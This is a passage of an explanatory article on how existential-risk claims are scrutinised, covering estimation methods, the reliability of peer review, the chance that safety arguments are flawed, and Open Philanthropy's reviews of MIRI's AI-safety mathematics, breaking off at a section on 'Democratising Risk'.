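# Peer review and outside scrutiny of existential-risk claims

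## What existential-risk claims are and how outsiders can check them

Existential risks are dangers that could wipe out humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. Researchers in a small field study them at university centres, charities and AI companies. They estimate how likely such disasters are, describe how they might happen and look for ways to prevent them. Funders and governments use the results when they choose which dangers to work on. Nobody can settle the claims by waiting for the event, so outsiders have to review the reasoning, ask other experts for their own estimates, or inspect evidence that an organisation has not published.

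### Definitions and kinds of claim

The philosopher Nick Bostrom first defined the term in *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), applying it to any risk whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The harm must be permanent. A world war fought with conventional weapons would be horrific, but Bostrom classed it as endurable because humanity could recover. The wider term "global catastrophic risk" covers any risk of very large worldwide harm, including harm short of extinction. A pandemic that killed a billion people would be a global catastrophe, but it would be existential only if the survivors never recovered.

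Bostrom also defined risk relative to what people know at the time. Before the first atomic test, some of the bomb's builders worried that it might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom counted it as an existential risk before the test because nobody could then be sure. On this view, a warning can be reasonable even if the danger later turns out not to be real, so it is hard to judge afterwards whether a warning was right or wrong.

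People in the field make four kinds of claim. The first puts a probability on a catastrophe, such as the chance of extinction within a century. The second describes a mechanism, meaning the steps by which a disaster would unfold. In one of Bostrom's examples, people tell a superintelligent machine to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns all the matter in the solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked. Researchers now use the word "misalignment" for an AI system's pursuit of goals that its developers did not intend. A mechanism can be possible even when the probability attached to it is far too high or too low. A reviewer needs expert knowledge of the technology or disease to judge the steps and skill in estimation to judge the probability, and few people have both.

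An assurance of safety is a claim that a danger is small enough to accept. Physicists make such claims before they switch on a new particle collider, and AI companies make them when they release a model. Engineers use the term "safety case" for a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. The people giving the assurance usually want the project to go ahead. This is a conflict of interest, meaning a tie of money, employment or friendship that could sway their judgement. People who issue warnings can have one too, if their income depends on donors' concern about the danger.

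The remaining kind is a claim that research has made progress, such as a theorem that is supposed to bring safe AI closer. Outsiders can check the proof, but whether the theorem makes anyone safer depends on a mechanism and a probability that they may not accept.

### Why ordinary feedback is missing

Outsiders can't score existential-risk researchers the way they can score a weather forecaster, by checking how often it rained on a hundred days when the forecast gave a 70% chance. The astronomer Carl Sagan remarked that apocalyptic predictions cannot be verified by experiment, "at least not more than once", and concluded that they need higher standards of evidence than other claims.

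Humanity's survival would be only weak evidence about which estimate of extinction risk was better. Suppose one researcher puts the chance of extinction this century at 10% and another puts it at 0.1% (both figures are invented). The first is giving survival a 90% chance and the second a 99.9% chance. If humanity survives, the result favours the second estimate by a factor of only 1.11, and it won't be available until the end of the century.

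Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood*, describe further obstacles. An assessment can change the risk it measures. If a government acts on a warning and no disaster follows, observers cannot easily tell whether a catastrophe was prevented or the warning was a false alarm. Another obstacle is the "anthropic shadow". No one could be alive to record a past event that killed everybody, so a historical record without such events is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Even for lesser disasters, the record is often too short. If an asteroid of a certain size strikes on average once in 250 years, there is a 67% chance that a given century contains no strike.

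Near misses give outsiders a little evidence for checking existential-risk claims. Astronomers can count asteroids that pass close to Earth, and historians can count the times nuclear war nearly started. If a theory of rare disasters also implies a rate for smaller, more common ones, outsiders can check that rate. A technology that does not exist yet may have no near misses or smaller disasters to count.

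### How researchers arrive at their numbers

Beard and colleagues collected 67 quantified claims about 13 kinds of hazard and sorted them by method. They then rated each method on four criteria: rigour (how well it uses scarce evidence), uncertainty (how well it handles what researchers do not know), accessibility (whether a small group can apply it) and utility (whether the results help with decisions).

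| Method | Rigour | Uncertainty | Accessibility | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Analytical arguments | Very low | Very low | High | Very low |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Fault trees | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Bayesian networks | High/medium | High | Low | Medium |
| Adapting large-scale models | High | High | Very low | High |
| One person's opinion | Low/medium | Very low | High | Low |
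| Averaged opinion surveys | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
| Weighted averages of opinion | Low/medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured expert elicitation | High/medium | Medium | Low | Medium |
| Prediction markets | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |

Analytical arguments use almost no evidence about particular hazards. The best known is the doomsday argument, which is based on humanity's present position in the sequence of all humans who will ever live. Proponents of different versions have estimated a 20% chance of extinction within a century and a chance below 2.5% over 5,100 years. Toy models are simple calculations from historical data. A fault tree works backwards from a disaster through the combinations of failures that could cause it, and a Bayesian network does the same while allowing for failures that depend on one another. As of 2020, nobody had applied Bayesian networks directly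 to existential risk. Specialists have also adapted large existing models, such as those for climate or influenza.

The other methods rest on judgement. About 45% of the sources relied at least partly on someone's opinion, without direct reference to a model, data or an analytical argument. Every source on AI was in this group.

The ratings are the three researchers' own informal judgements, and another team might move several of them up or down a step. Even so, the three methods rated high for accessibility, meaning that any small group can use them, are rated no higher than low/medium for rigour. A clear method also doesn't guarantee agreement. Two groups of scientists used the same toy model to estimate the risk of a pandemic from laboratory work on influenza, and their estimates differed by a factor of more than ten million.

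Beard and colleagues found no single best method for estimating existential risk. They were more critical of people in the field for repeating poorly made estimates when better ones existed. Many authors had also left out their reasoning or their degree of uncertainty, both of which outsiders need to check an estimate. Including them would have taken little effort. Beard and colleagues attribute these omissions to concern for reputation, since admitting doubt makes an author look less credible and showing the reasoning can expose mistakes.

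### Forms of outside scrutiny

Six forms of checking are in use, and they test rather different things.

- In journal peer review, other specialists assess a piece of research for a journal or conference that decides whether to publish it. They look at the method, the reasoning and the use of earlier work. They seldom repeat the analysis, and they never see work that stays in the grey literature, meaning reports, preprints and forum posts published without journal review.
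- A commissioned review is an assessment that a funder or author asks chosen experts to write, outside any journal. It can go through a long document step by step and show where informed readers part company with the author. It leaves open what experts whom nobody invited would have thought, and the person who commissioned it is free to ignore it.
- Competitive funding sets proposals against one another. Judges learn which applicants look most promising by the funder's criteria, but not whether even the best proposal is any good, or whether the risk deserves the money.
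- Forecasting asks people for probabilities, ideally people with a track record. Superforecasters are those with a record of unusually accurate forecasts on short-run questions. Their estimates show whether careful outsiders, given the same arguments, arrive at similar numbers. Whether their skill carries over to rare events decades away is unknown, and Beard and colleagues note that their accuracy fell markedly on questions more than 12 months ahead.
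- Expert panels bring specialists together to exchange reasons and revise their views. In the Delphi technique, a facilitator circulates anonymous answers over several rounds. A panel can reveal which disagreements survive discussion. It cannot show that the consensus is right, and whoever picks the members shapes the result.
- External review is assessment of an organisation's own report by people who do not work for it. With confidential access, the reviewers can compare a company's public argument with its internal evidence. Readers outside still have to trust a summary they cannot check, and the reviewers cannot assess what the company did not show them.

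The process of questioning experts can itself be informative. Beard and colleagues describe how the researcher David Manheim asked infectious-disease experts whether a natural disease could kill a billion people. Many disputed that this could ever happen. Manheim then pressed them for a fundamental reason why it was impossible and had them imagine what properties such a disease would need. After that, only one still ruled it out. A postal survey would have recorded only the initial, confident "no". None of the experts was willing to be quoted, because even discussing the subject seemed bad for their reputations.

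### How reliable peer review is

Peer review is the most prestigious of these methods, and researchers have measured its consistency. NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, has twice sent a sample of its submissions to two independent committees. Cortes and Lawrence, who organised the 2014 experiment, reported in *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (2021) that the committees reached different decisions on 43 of 166 papers, or 25.9%.

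The conference repeated the test on a larger scale in 2021, sending a random tenth of submissions to two committees without telling the reviewers. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023) analysed 882 papers in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* and found that the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of them, or 23.0%. If both committees had accepted papers at random at the same rate, 22.7%, they would have disagreed on 2 × 0.227 × 0.773, or 35.1%, so the reviewers did better than chance, but not by a wide margin. Of the papers that one committee accepted, the other rejected 50.6%.

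Much of this disagreement is harmless. When the organisers showed the senior reviewers the other committee's discussion, the reviewers described the paper as borderline, with no real dispute, in 48% of their answers. Counting such near-ties as agreement lowers the rate of inconsistent decisions to 16.0%. In other cases, which matter most for a claim about catastrophe, one committee had found a serious problem, such as an incorrect proof, that the other had overlooked.

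Cortes and Lawrence traced the noise in the 2014 scores to reviewers' opinions. After they adjusted for each reviewer's general harshness or generosity, about half of the remaining variation in scores was particular to the individual reviewer. Scores correlated with later citations among rejected papers but not among accepted ones, so the process was better at spotting weak work than at ranking good work. They also warned against treating consistency as the goal, because committees that chose papers by the number of references would agree with each other and still be wrong.

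More recent data support the same conclusion. Huang (2026), in *The Review Lottery*, used public review scores from ICLR, another large machine-learning conference, to estimate that a second committee would have changed 20–25% of decisions made between 2017 and 2025, with no robust trend over that period. The estimate is probably too low, since the method understated disagreement when Huang tried it on the 2021 experiment.

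Two reviewers can agree and still both miss an error. In a trial at the medical journal *BMJ*, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect*, Schroter, Black and colleagues (2008) sent 607 reviewers three papers, each with nine major errors planted in it. On average the reviewers found 2.58 errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Training the reviewers made little difference.

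Errors therefore get into print. In *To Err Is Human* (2025), Bianchi, Kwon and colleagues used a checker based on the language model GPT-5 to look for mistakes in 2,500 published AI papers. It flagged at least one potentially substantive mistake in 23.8% to 36.0% of the papers, depending on the venue. Human experts confirmed 83.2% of a sample of its findings, and it caught only 60% of the errors the team planted as a test. Most of the mistakes it found were minor, and even a substantive mistake doesn't necessarily invalidate a paper's conclusion.

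AI reviewers now find many errors but can miss omissions. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The best single system caught 71, and all the systems together caught 93. The test did not count false alarms, so these figures overstate the systems' usefulness to a busy editor. The seven errors that every system missed were all omissions, where Litvak had deleted something the reader needed. Omissions are a particular worry in arguments about catastrophe, because the fatal flaw may be a process that nobody thought to include.

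### The chance that the argument is wrong

How much does an undetected flaw matter? Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, answered with a short piece of probability theory. Let X be the catastrophe and let A mean that the safety argument is sound. The argument is either sound or not, so the probability of catastrophe splits into two parts:

P(X) = P(X and A) + P(X and not A)

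By the definition of conditional probability, P(X and A) equals P(X|A) × P(A), where P(X|A) is the probability of X given A. Treating the other part in the same way gives

P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A)

Readers of a safety report learn only P(X|A), the chance of disaster if the reasoning holds. They want P(X).

Particle colliders were the test case. Before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven National Laboratory, some people feared it might create "strangelets", hypothetical clumps of matter that could convert the whole Earth into strangelets. Physicists replied that cosmic rays constantly produce violent collisions throughout the universe without destroying the Moon or the stars. One influential analysis, a key part of the RHIC safety report, put the chance of a dangerous strangelet below 2 × 10⁻⁹ (two in a billion) per year of operation.

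Take some invented numbers of that order. Let P(X|A) be 10⁻⁹, let the chance of a flaw in the argument be 10⁻³, and let the chance of disaster if there is a flaw be 10⁻⁴. Then

P(X) = 10⁻⁹ × 0.999 + 10⁻⁴ × 10⁻³ ≈ 1.01 × 10⁻⁷

That is about a hundred times the headline figure, and 99% of it comes from the possibility of a flaw. In Ord and colleagues' example, the chance of disaster given a flaw is 10⁻³, and the overall probability of disaster is about one in a million.

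A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw is a modest assumption. The strangelet analysis needed about 30 steps, and an error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give a 0.3% chance of at least one error. Ord and colleagues sort the possible errors into three groups: the background theory may be inadequate, the model may leave something out, or the calculation may contain a mistake. Their example of a bad model comes from the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954. The bomb's designers understood the physics but neglected a reaction involving lithium-7, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the predicted 4 to 8.

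The RHIC argument had a gap that expert reviewers missed. In 2005, when the collider had been running for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom pointed out that Earth's survival is poor evidence of safety, because observers can only find themselves on a planet that has survived. Finding this gap did not show that the collider was dangerous. Tegmark and Bostrom repaired the argument with evidence about when planets formed, and their new bound on the risk was below 10⁻¹² per year.

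The formula is hard to act on because nobody knows what to put for P(X|not A). A flawed safety argument returns the reader to whatever seemed likely beforehand, which need not be disaster. Ord and colleagues concede that this term is the hardest to estimate, and ask instead how small it would have to be for the risk to be acceptable. For CERN's Large Hadron Collider, they supposed that society would tolerate 1,000 expected deaths and that the chance of a flaw in the safety argument was one in 10,000. The chance of the world ending, given a flaw, would then have to be below 0.15%. They thought that nobody should assume so low a value without an argument for it. A physicist might answer that destroying a planet is difficult and that the true chance is lower than 0.15%. The formula shows that this dispute is about P(X|not A), but cannot settle it.

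It also shows where extra work helps most. In the invented example, better physics that lowered P(X|A) from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻¹² would leave the total at about 10⁻⁷, while reducing the chance of a flaw from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁴ through more checking would lower the total to about 10⁻⁸. By this reasoning, making an already tiny estimate of P(X|A) even smaller adds almost no assurance. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the LHC physicist Michelangelo Mangano once spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a black-hole disaster, but no human argument is anywhere near that reliable.

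A clean report from one reviewer provides little assurance that a safety argument is sound. If reviewers missed 70% of serious flaws, roughly the rate in the *BMJ* trial, one clean report would lower a 10⁻³ chance of a serious flaw only to about 7 × 10⁻⁴. Clean reports from ten reviewers would lower it to about 3 × 10⁻⁵, provided that they missed flaws independently. But people who have the same training or rely on the same theory tend to miss the same things, and then a tenth reviewer adds very little. Litvak's seven omissions, which no system caught, are a small example of this.

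Ord and colleagues therefore recommend independent replication of calculations, separate arguments for the same conclusion, and a "red team" whose job is to argue that the danger is real. They praise the LHC's black-hole analysis for its layers, each of which matters only if the ones before it fail. The first is that any black holes would evaporate. If they did not, they would be unable to shed their electric charge, and cosmic rays would already have made similar ones that stop inside stars. If they could shed it, they would either grow too slowly to matter or have long ago destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars that astronomers can still see.

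The formula applies equally to arguments for high risk. P(X) is a weighted average, so the possibility of a flaw pulls any estimate towards P(X|not A), whether that is lower or higher. Suppose an author argues for a 90% chance of catastrophe, and a reader sees a 30% chance of a serious flaw and would otherwise put the danger at 5%. The reader's estimate should be 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.3, or 64.5%. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a flaw, which multiplied the collider estimate by a hundred, would lower this one only from 90% to 89.9%. Critics of a high estimate therefore have to show that a serious flaw is fairly likely, unless the author has claimed near-certainty. An estimate that humanity has a one-in-a-billion chance of survival depends on the soundness of its argument as heavily as the collider estimate did.

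## A funder's outside reviews of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a small charity in Berkeley, California, whose staff have warned since the early 2000s that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. From 2013 it concentrated on mathematics intended to make such AI safe. Holden Karnofsky and his colleagues assessed the institute in 2012, 2016 and 2017, first at the charity evaluator GiveWell and later at the funder Open Philanthropy, and published their reasons each time.

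### Karnofsky's critique of 2012

In 2012 MIRI was still called the Singularity Institute, and donors had repeatedly asked GiveWell to evaluate it. In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend it. He began with the institute's argument as he understood it. Within 20 to 100 years, someone may build an AI vastly more intelligent than any human. It would probably pursue a fixed goal, and nobody would be able to stop it. Almost any goal would be disastrous for humanity unless the designers had taken great care, so researchers need a theory of how to make an AI "Friendly" before anyone builds one.

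Karnofsky doubted that such a theory could make the AI safe. Even if 100 of the world's most intelligent and experienced people checked the argument and found no flaw, he put the chance of disaster above 90%, because nobody would have tested the theory by experiment before the world depended on it. He quoted a comparison with cryptography, where researchers often prove a system secure and later find a mistake in the proof or in their definition of security. Ord and colleagues had put the same worry about flawed arguments into a formula, but Karnofsky thought a fatal flaw very likely.

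He also thought that the institute had overlooked a safer design, a "tool" AI that would work out which action scores best and display it, as Google Maps displays a route. An "agent" would carry out the action itself. Every program he knew of could run as a tool, and he expected advanced AI to do so by default. Companies have since built many AI systems that act on their own, so this expectation has not held up well. He also objected that the institute's scenario depended on too many specific assumptions. He put the chance above 90% that the distinction between Friendly and unfriendly goals would turn out to be meaningless or unimportant.

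His other complaints were about the organisation. It had published an enormous amount without clearly answering any of these objections. Its best-known supporters, the investor Peter Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, had not publicly endorsed its specific arguments. Its staff seemed to believe they were unusually rational, but had passed up chances to test this by achieving something outsiders would recognise. It had also lost $118,803 to theft in 2009, when its annual budget was $541,080.

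Karnofsky listed things that could change his mind, including a clear statement from Thiel or Kurzweil supporting the institute's views and a harmless but impressive innovation, preferably one that could make money. A profitable product would have shown that the staff were capable, though not that AI was dangerous. He asked for such evidence because charities seldom get the feedback that customers give a business, and a charity working on a theory of future AI gets even less. He also promised to read up to 50,000 words of official reply.

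Luke Muehlhauser, the institute's executive director, wrote that the complaints were either correct or, if incorrect, had not yet been answered clearly in writing. He listed improvements that included a strategic plan, a donor database, closer monitoring of its bank accounts, and more peer-reviewed publications due in 2012 than in all earlier years combined. He admitted that a beginner's handbook on running nonprofits recommended several of these fixes. He said the changes began in September 2011, before Karnofsky's critique appeared, so the critique cannot have caused all of them. The institute did not concede the argument about tool AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, its best-known researcher, replied that a system built only to give answers would have hidden dangers of its own, and that making it safe would take the same expertise as making an agent safe.

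### The review of 2016

By 2016 Karnofsky was executive director of Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of existential-risk work. He and his colleagues considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to hire four to six more full-time researchers. MIRI's budget was then about $2 million a year. Its research did not fit neatly into any academic field, and Open Philanthropy found it especially hard to evaluate, so the funder commissioned a review.

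MIRI submitted five papers or results from the previous 18 months that it considered particularly noteworthy. Open Philanthropy had asked for work by newer staff, to see what an extra researcher might contribute. It also wanted to avoid older papers that MIRI might have written with Paul Christiano, who advised Open Philanthropy.

Four of the five papers dealt with "logical uncertainty", the problem of giving sensible probabilities to mathematical statements that nobody has yet worked out. For example, nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, so a sensible person would give each digit from 0 to 9 a probability of about 1/10. But standard probability theory gives the true digit a probability of 1 and the others 0, because it assumes an unlimited ability to calculate. The remaining paper was about "reflective reasoning", or how a computer system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

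The review had several parts:

- Two of four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) reviewed each of the four works that MIRI had written up.
- Open Philanthropy also commissioned eight external reviewers, of whom seven were computer science professors and one was a graduate student.
- The fifth result, on "logical induction", had no external reviewer, because MIRI had not written it up and wanted it kept confidential. Christiano and Daniel Dewey, Open Philanthropy's programme officer for AI risk, reviewed it after a presentation in person.
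- Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research agenda and its relevance to safer AI.
- The advisers and the funder's staff then met for a day to compare their impressions.

Their verdict was mostly unfavourable. They thought MIRI had made relatively limited progress on its agenda, and that the agenda had little potential to reduce the danger from AI compared with other research they might fund. They called their judgement of its potential particularly tentative, and some advisers thought a version of the approach could be valuable. But the advisers strongly agreed that the work was especially unlikely to help if deep learning, the training of large neural networks, produced transformative AI within 20 years.

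Most reviewers found the work technically "nontrivial, but unimpressive". The exception was the paper on reflective reasoning, "Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL", in which Benja Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar got a proof-checking program to reason about proofs in its own logic. Open Philanthropy's *Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent Papers from MIRI's Agent Foundations Research Agenda* (2016) include an external reviewer's estimate that only about 20 people in the world had the background to start such a project immediately. One of the funder's advisers thought it the most impressive MIRI work they knew of, but rated it "less promising than usual" as safety research. The adviser expected future AI to rely on rules of thumb rather than proving theorems, and so thought the problem the paper addressed would probably never arise.

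"Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" received much harsher reviews. The paper is about learning to make predictions when the right answers arrive after longer and longer waits. One external reviewer found gaps in the proof of the main result and thought an expert could reproduce the work in a couple of weeks, plus a month or two to write it up correctly. The second thought any competent graduate student could derive the main results "in a day or two", and also complained of loose argument but did not identify the same gaps. The conference experiments found this kind of difference between reviewers too.

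Open Philanthropy's staff summed up the submitted work as roughly what an intelligent but unsupervised graduate student might produce in one to three years. The advisers thought a supervised student would do substantially more. The comparison covers only the five submissions, and the selection favoured newer staff, so it doesn't measure everything MIRI had done.

The funder nevertheless gave MIRI $500,000 for a year. The funder's staff were unsure of their own assessment and saw value in paying for an unusual line of research that few others would support. They also wanted to recognise MIRI's early work in drawing attention to the danger from AI, and to compensate its senior staff for the time the review had taken. They thought someone could argue for any figure from zero to $1.5 million a year, and chose the one they felt would most accurately signal their attitude.

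### MIRI's predictions about its reviewers

Before the reviews came in, Nick Beckstead, who led the investigation for Open Philanthropy, asked MIRI to predict them. He thought the predictions might help the funder interpret the results. Nate Soares, by then MIRI's executive director, published his forecasts and a reply to the reviewers in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers* (2016).

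| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | What the external reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Sound, but not very interesting |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Minor result with gaps in the proofs |
| Optimal Predictors (draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed opinions |
| Proof-Producing Reflection for HOL | 25% | 65% | 10% | Impressive |

Soares was broadly right that the reviewers would be unimpressed, but he missed two things. He gave only a 10% chance of a good review to the paper that its reviewer admired. He also wrote that he would be "quite surprised" if anyone found the "Asymptotic Convergence" result incorrect, apart from typos. He later conceded that the proof was "a bit lax", and his colleague Jessica Taylor published clarifications.

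He accepted much of the other criticism too, and thought neither "Inductive Coherence" nor "Asymptotic Convergence" was compelling alone. "Inductive Coherence" gave a way to assign probabilities that respect logical relations, so that the probabilities of two claims known to exclude each other never add up to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence" gave a way to learn from patterns, such as how often each digit of π has turned up so far. MIRI was interested in how the simplest method for either task interfered with the other.

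Some of the disagreement came from different standards. A reviewer of "Inductive Coherence" objected that its method takes doubly exponential time, meaning the number of steps grows roughly like 2 to the power 2ⁿ, or about 10³⁰⁸ steps when n = 10. Soares answered that earlier ideal theories of reasoning were impossible to compute, so a method that would eventually finish was progress. He traced the deeper dispute to two questions that checking the proofs could not settle: how hard it would be to make advanced AI safe without a principled understanding of how it reasons, and whether basic research could change which kind of AI people built first.

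More generally, MIRI had told Open Philanthropy that reviewers would probably be unimpressed, whether or not MIRI had made substantial progress, unless they had far more time to talk with its researchers. Yudkowsky gave one reason in advance, saying he expected ideas that really made AI safe to have very simple cores and thought that a reviewer who had not struggled with the problem for years would think, "Oh I could have thought of that."

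Bayes' rule shows how much a review is worth in that situation. Let G mean that MIRI has made real progress and U that the reviewers are unimpressed. Then

odds of G after the review = odds of G before × P(U|G) / P(U|not G)

If both probabilities are 90%, the fraction equals 1 and the review should not change anyone's mind. Suppose instead, using invented figures, that reviewers would be unimpressed 80% of the time if the progress were real and 95% of the time if it were not. A reader who was 50% confident that the progress was real should drop only to about 46% after a poor review. A good review would have a 20% chance if the progress were real and a 5% chance if it were not, so it would raise the same reader to 80%. If MIRI was right about its reviewers, poor reviews were only weak evidence against its progress, while good ones would be strong evidence for it.

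The prediction does little to help MIRI's case, because a group that had achieved nothing could have made it just as confidently. It gives a donor who already had doubts no reason to drop them. It also doesn't account for some of the findings. A reviewer can correctly identify a gap in a proof while misunderstanding why anyone wanted the theorem. And the reviewer of the HOL paper recognised difficult work without long conversations with MIRI, although that paper belonged to an established field.

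The argument continued in the comments on a fundraising appeal that MIRI posted in 2016. A reader named Gregory pointed out that Open Philanthropy had given MIRI an unusually sympathetic hearing. He wrote that blaming the result on a lack of understanding made MIRI look "more like a mystical tradition than a research group". Soares blamed an honest miscommunication. He said he had tried to tell the funder that these papers provided little evidence about MIRI's technical ability, but its staff thought he meant only that the external reviews would provide little evidence. He admitted that he had explained himself badly to Dewey and wasted much of their time together. He also noted that Open Philanthropy had declined to review a paper on the "grain of truth" problem in game theory because it thought the paper did not fit its other criteria. Soares had given that paper at least a 40% chance of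 a good external review.

Open Philanthropy knew about the prediction when it reached its verdict. It was already having long conversations with MIRI and other researchers, and saw no other compelling alternative to asking experts.

### The shortage of independent experts

Few people were clearly qualified to judge this research. Open Philanthropy had particular trouble finding someone with the right background for the HOL paper, which had only one external reviewer.

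The people who knew the subject best tended to know MIRI as well. Christiano had thought about the relevant questions for longer than the other advisers and was the most optimistic about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy suggested that he might understand it better, but his collaboration with MIRI could also explain his optimism, and one person's opinion cannot show which explanation is right. Dewey had worked with the institute too. Amodei and Beckstead had commented on a draft of Karnofsky's 2012 critique, so neither was new to the dispute.

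The external reviewers are anonymous, as is usual in peer review, so readers cannot check their expertise or ties. At least one had little background in MIRI's work. This reviewer looked "not very carefully" at two or three of the researchers' other papers, then said the researchers had "no real computer science sensibilities".

The ties that Open Philanthropy disclosed would mostly have favoured MIRI, which makes the poor verdict on the papers easier to believe. The ties matter more in judging the grant, because Open Philanthropy listed MIRI's similar values as one of its reasons for giving money and let MIRI's staff review its account of the decision before publication.

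### The grant of 2017

Open Philanthropy had planned a deeper reassessment after two years, but it acted sooner. In 2017 it awarded MIRI $3.75 million over three years to cover about half of the institute's budget.

The main new evidence was one very positive review of logical induction, a result that no external reviewer had assessed in 2016 and that MIRI had since released as a paper. It lets a reasoner both respect logical relations between mathematical claims and learn from patterns before anyone has found a proof, two abilities that the earlier papers had treated separately. The reviewer was a machine-learning researcher with an interest in AI safety and an outstanding reputation in the field. Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's technical work.

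By MIRI's own account of its reviewers, such praise should have been rare and therefore informative. But how informative it is also depends on how many people a funder asks. If ten reviewers judged independently, the invented figures above would give an 89% chance of at least one good review with real progress and a 40% chance without it. A donor who heard only that at least one reviewer was enthusiastic should then multiply the odds of progress by about 2.2, not by 4. If the donor also learned that the other nine were unimpressed, the full result would count slightly against MIRI. This calculation treats all reviewers as equally good judges of the same work, whereas Open Philanthropy gave extra weight to an exceptional researcher, and logical induction was a stronger result than the papers the earlier external reviewers had seen.

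The new review dealt mainly with technical quality, where the 2016 verdict had been weak. It did much less to show that the research would make AI safer. Open Philanthropy wrote that its advisers' views, on balance, still left it sceptical of the research's value, but the claim that the work had a "nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable" now seemed much better supported. In 2017 Dewey gave about a 10% chance that this line of research, once mature, would significantly help people build safe AI. He still favoured some support, partly because other funders were likely to neglect it.

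A funder can sensibly pay for a project that it expects to fail if success would be valuable enough. The grant therefore showed that Open Philanthropy thought the gamble was worth the money, not that MIRI's theorems were correct, that its approach would work, or that its estimate of the danger from AI was sound. The rise from $500,000 to $1.25 million a year is also not a measure of improvement in the research. Open Philanthropy gave more partly because it had made more grants in the field by 2017 and worried less that a large one would look like an outsized endorsement.

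Other donors may read a grant differently, especially in a field with few large funders. MIRI's 2016 fundraiser brought in $589,248 against a basic target of $750,000, although later donations that year made up the difference. Gregory suspected that the critical review had put people off. Soares also thought donors might have expected Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI from then on. MIRI's 2017 fundraiser passed its third and final target (MIRI, 2017), but none of these totals measures what donors thought of the mathematics.

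Gregory had bet the researcher Carl Shulman $1,000, at even odds, that Open Philanthropy's next review would not judge MIRI's research more favourably. He lost, and the money went to MIRI at Shulman's request. The bet had a clear result within about a year, which is rare in this field, but it tested a prediction about a funder's opinion, not the quality of the research.

### What became of the research

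MIRI dates its focus on foundational mathematics to 2013–2018, and technical research more broadly remained its main activity until about 2022. In 2024 it shifted its strategy to warning policymakers and the public. Readers of its June 2024 newsletter (MIRI 2024) asked how Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and their colleagues would support themselves now that the institute no longer sponsored them. Garrabrant was the lead author of both "Inductive Coherence" and "Asymptotic Convergence", and Demski co-wrote the first.

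By then, Soares and Yudkowsky had given up on the hope behind the programme, at least for now. A discussion of MIRI's new strategy (2024) records their view that humanity should not try to solve the technical problem at its current level of intelligence. They would rather stop the development of advanced AI and find ways to make people smarter first.

The leading AI systems of 2026 were built with deep learning, the case in which Open Philanthropy's advisers had thought MIRI's mathematics least likely to help. Their doubts about its relevance look justified so far. Soares could reply that he had always thought it very hard to make such systems safe without a better theory, and that the lack of one is a reason to stop building them.

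MIRI now campaigns for a worldwide halt to the race towards superintelligent AI. Yudkowsky and Soares published a bestselling book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in 2025, and the institute's governance team drafted an international agreement to bring this about. MIRI still supported a small amount of in-house technical research in 2025 and expected to spend about $7.1 million that year (MIRI, 2025). Its fundraiser that December, the first in six years, had a target of $6 million. MIRI received $1.8 million from small donors and $1.6 million in matching money from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. *Announcing: AI StopWatch* (2026) introduced its new channel for AI news and analysis. MIRI has also written policy memos, including one on China's willingness to negotiate.

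The institute now also has the prominent supporters that Karnofsky said it lacked in 2012. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, the geneticist George Church and the economist Ben Bernanke all wrote endorsements for the book. A few lines of praise are a much weaker check than a technical review, and these support a public warning, not the mathematics that Open Philanthropy's reviewers examined.

That warning depends on claims about how likely the harm is and how it would happen. Soares, now MIRI's president, said there was a more than 50% chance that AI will cause human extinction within a decade, in an interview covered in IBTimes UK's *AI Safety Leader Halts Retirement Savings, Fearing Technology Could Wipe Out Humanity* (2026). Open Philanthropy had noticed in 2016 that MIRI seemed to rate the danger unusually high, but it never asked its external reviewers whether MIRI's estimate was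 right.

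## "Democratising Risk" and the dispute over who reviews the field

Open Philanthropy chose the people who reviewed MIRI, and by 2021 it was also a leading funder of the wider field from which other critics might have come. That December, two researchers from within it, Carla Zoe Cremer of the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and Luke Kemp of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, objected to the field's dependence on a few donors, among other things. In *Democratising Risk*, Cremer and Kemp (2021) argued that existing ways of studying existential risk were "not yet fit for purpose" and might even increase the danger.

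### The criticism of the field's outlook

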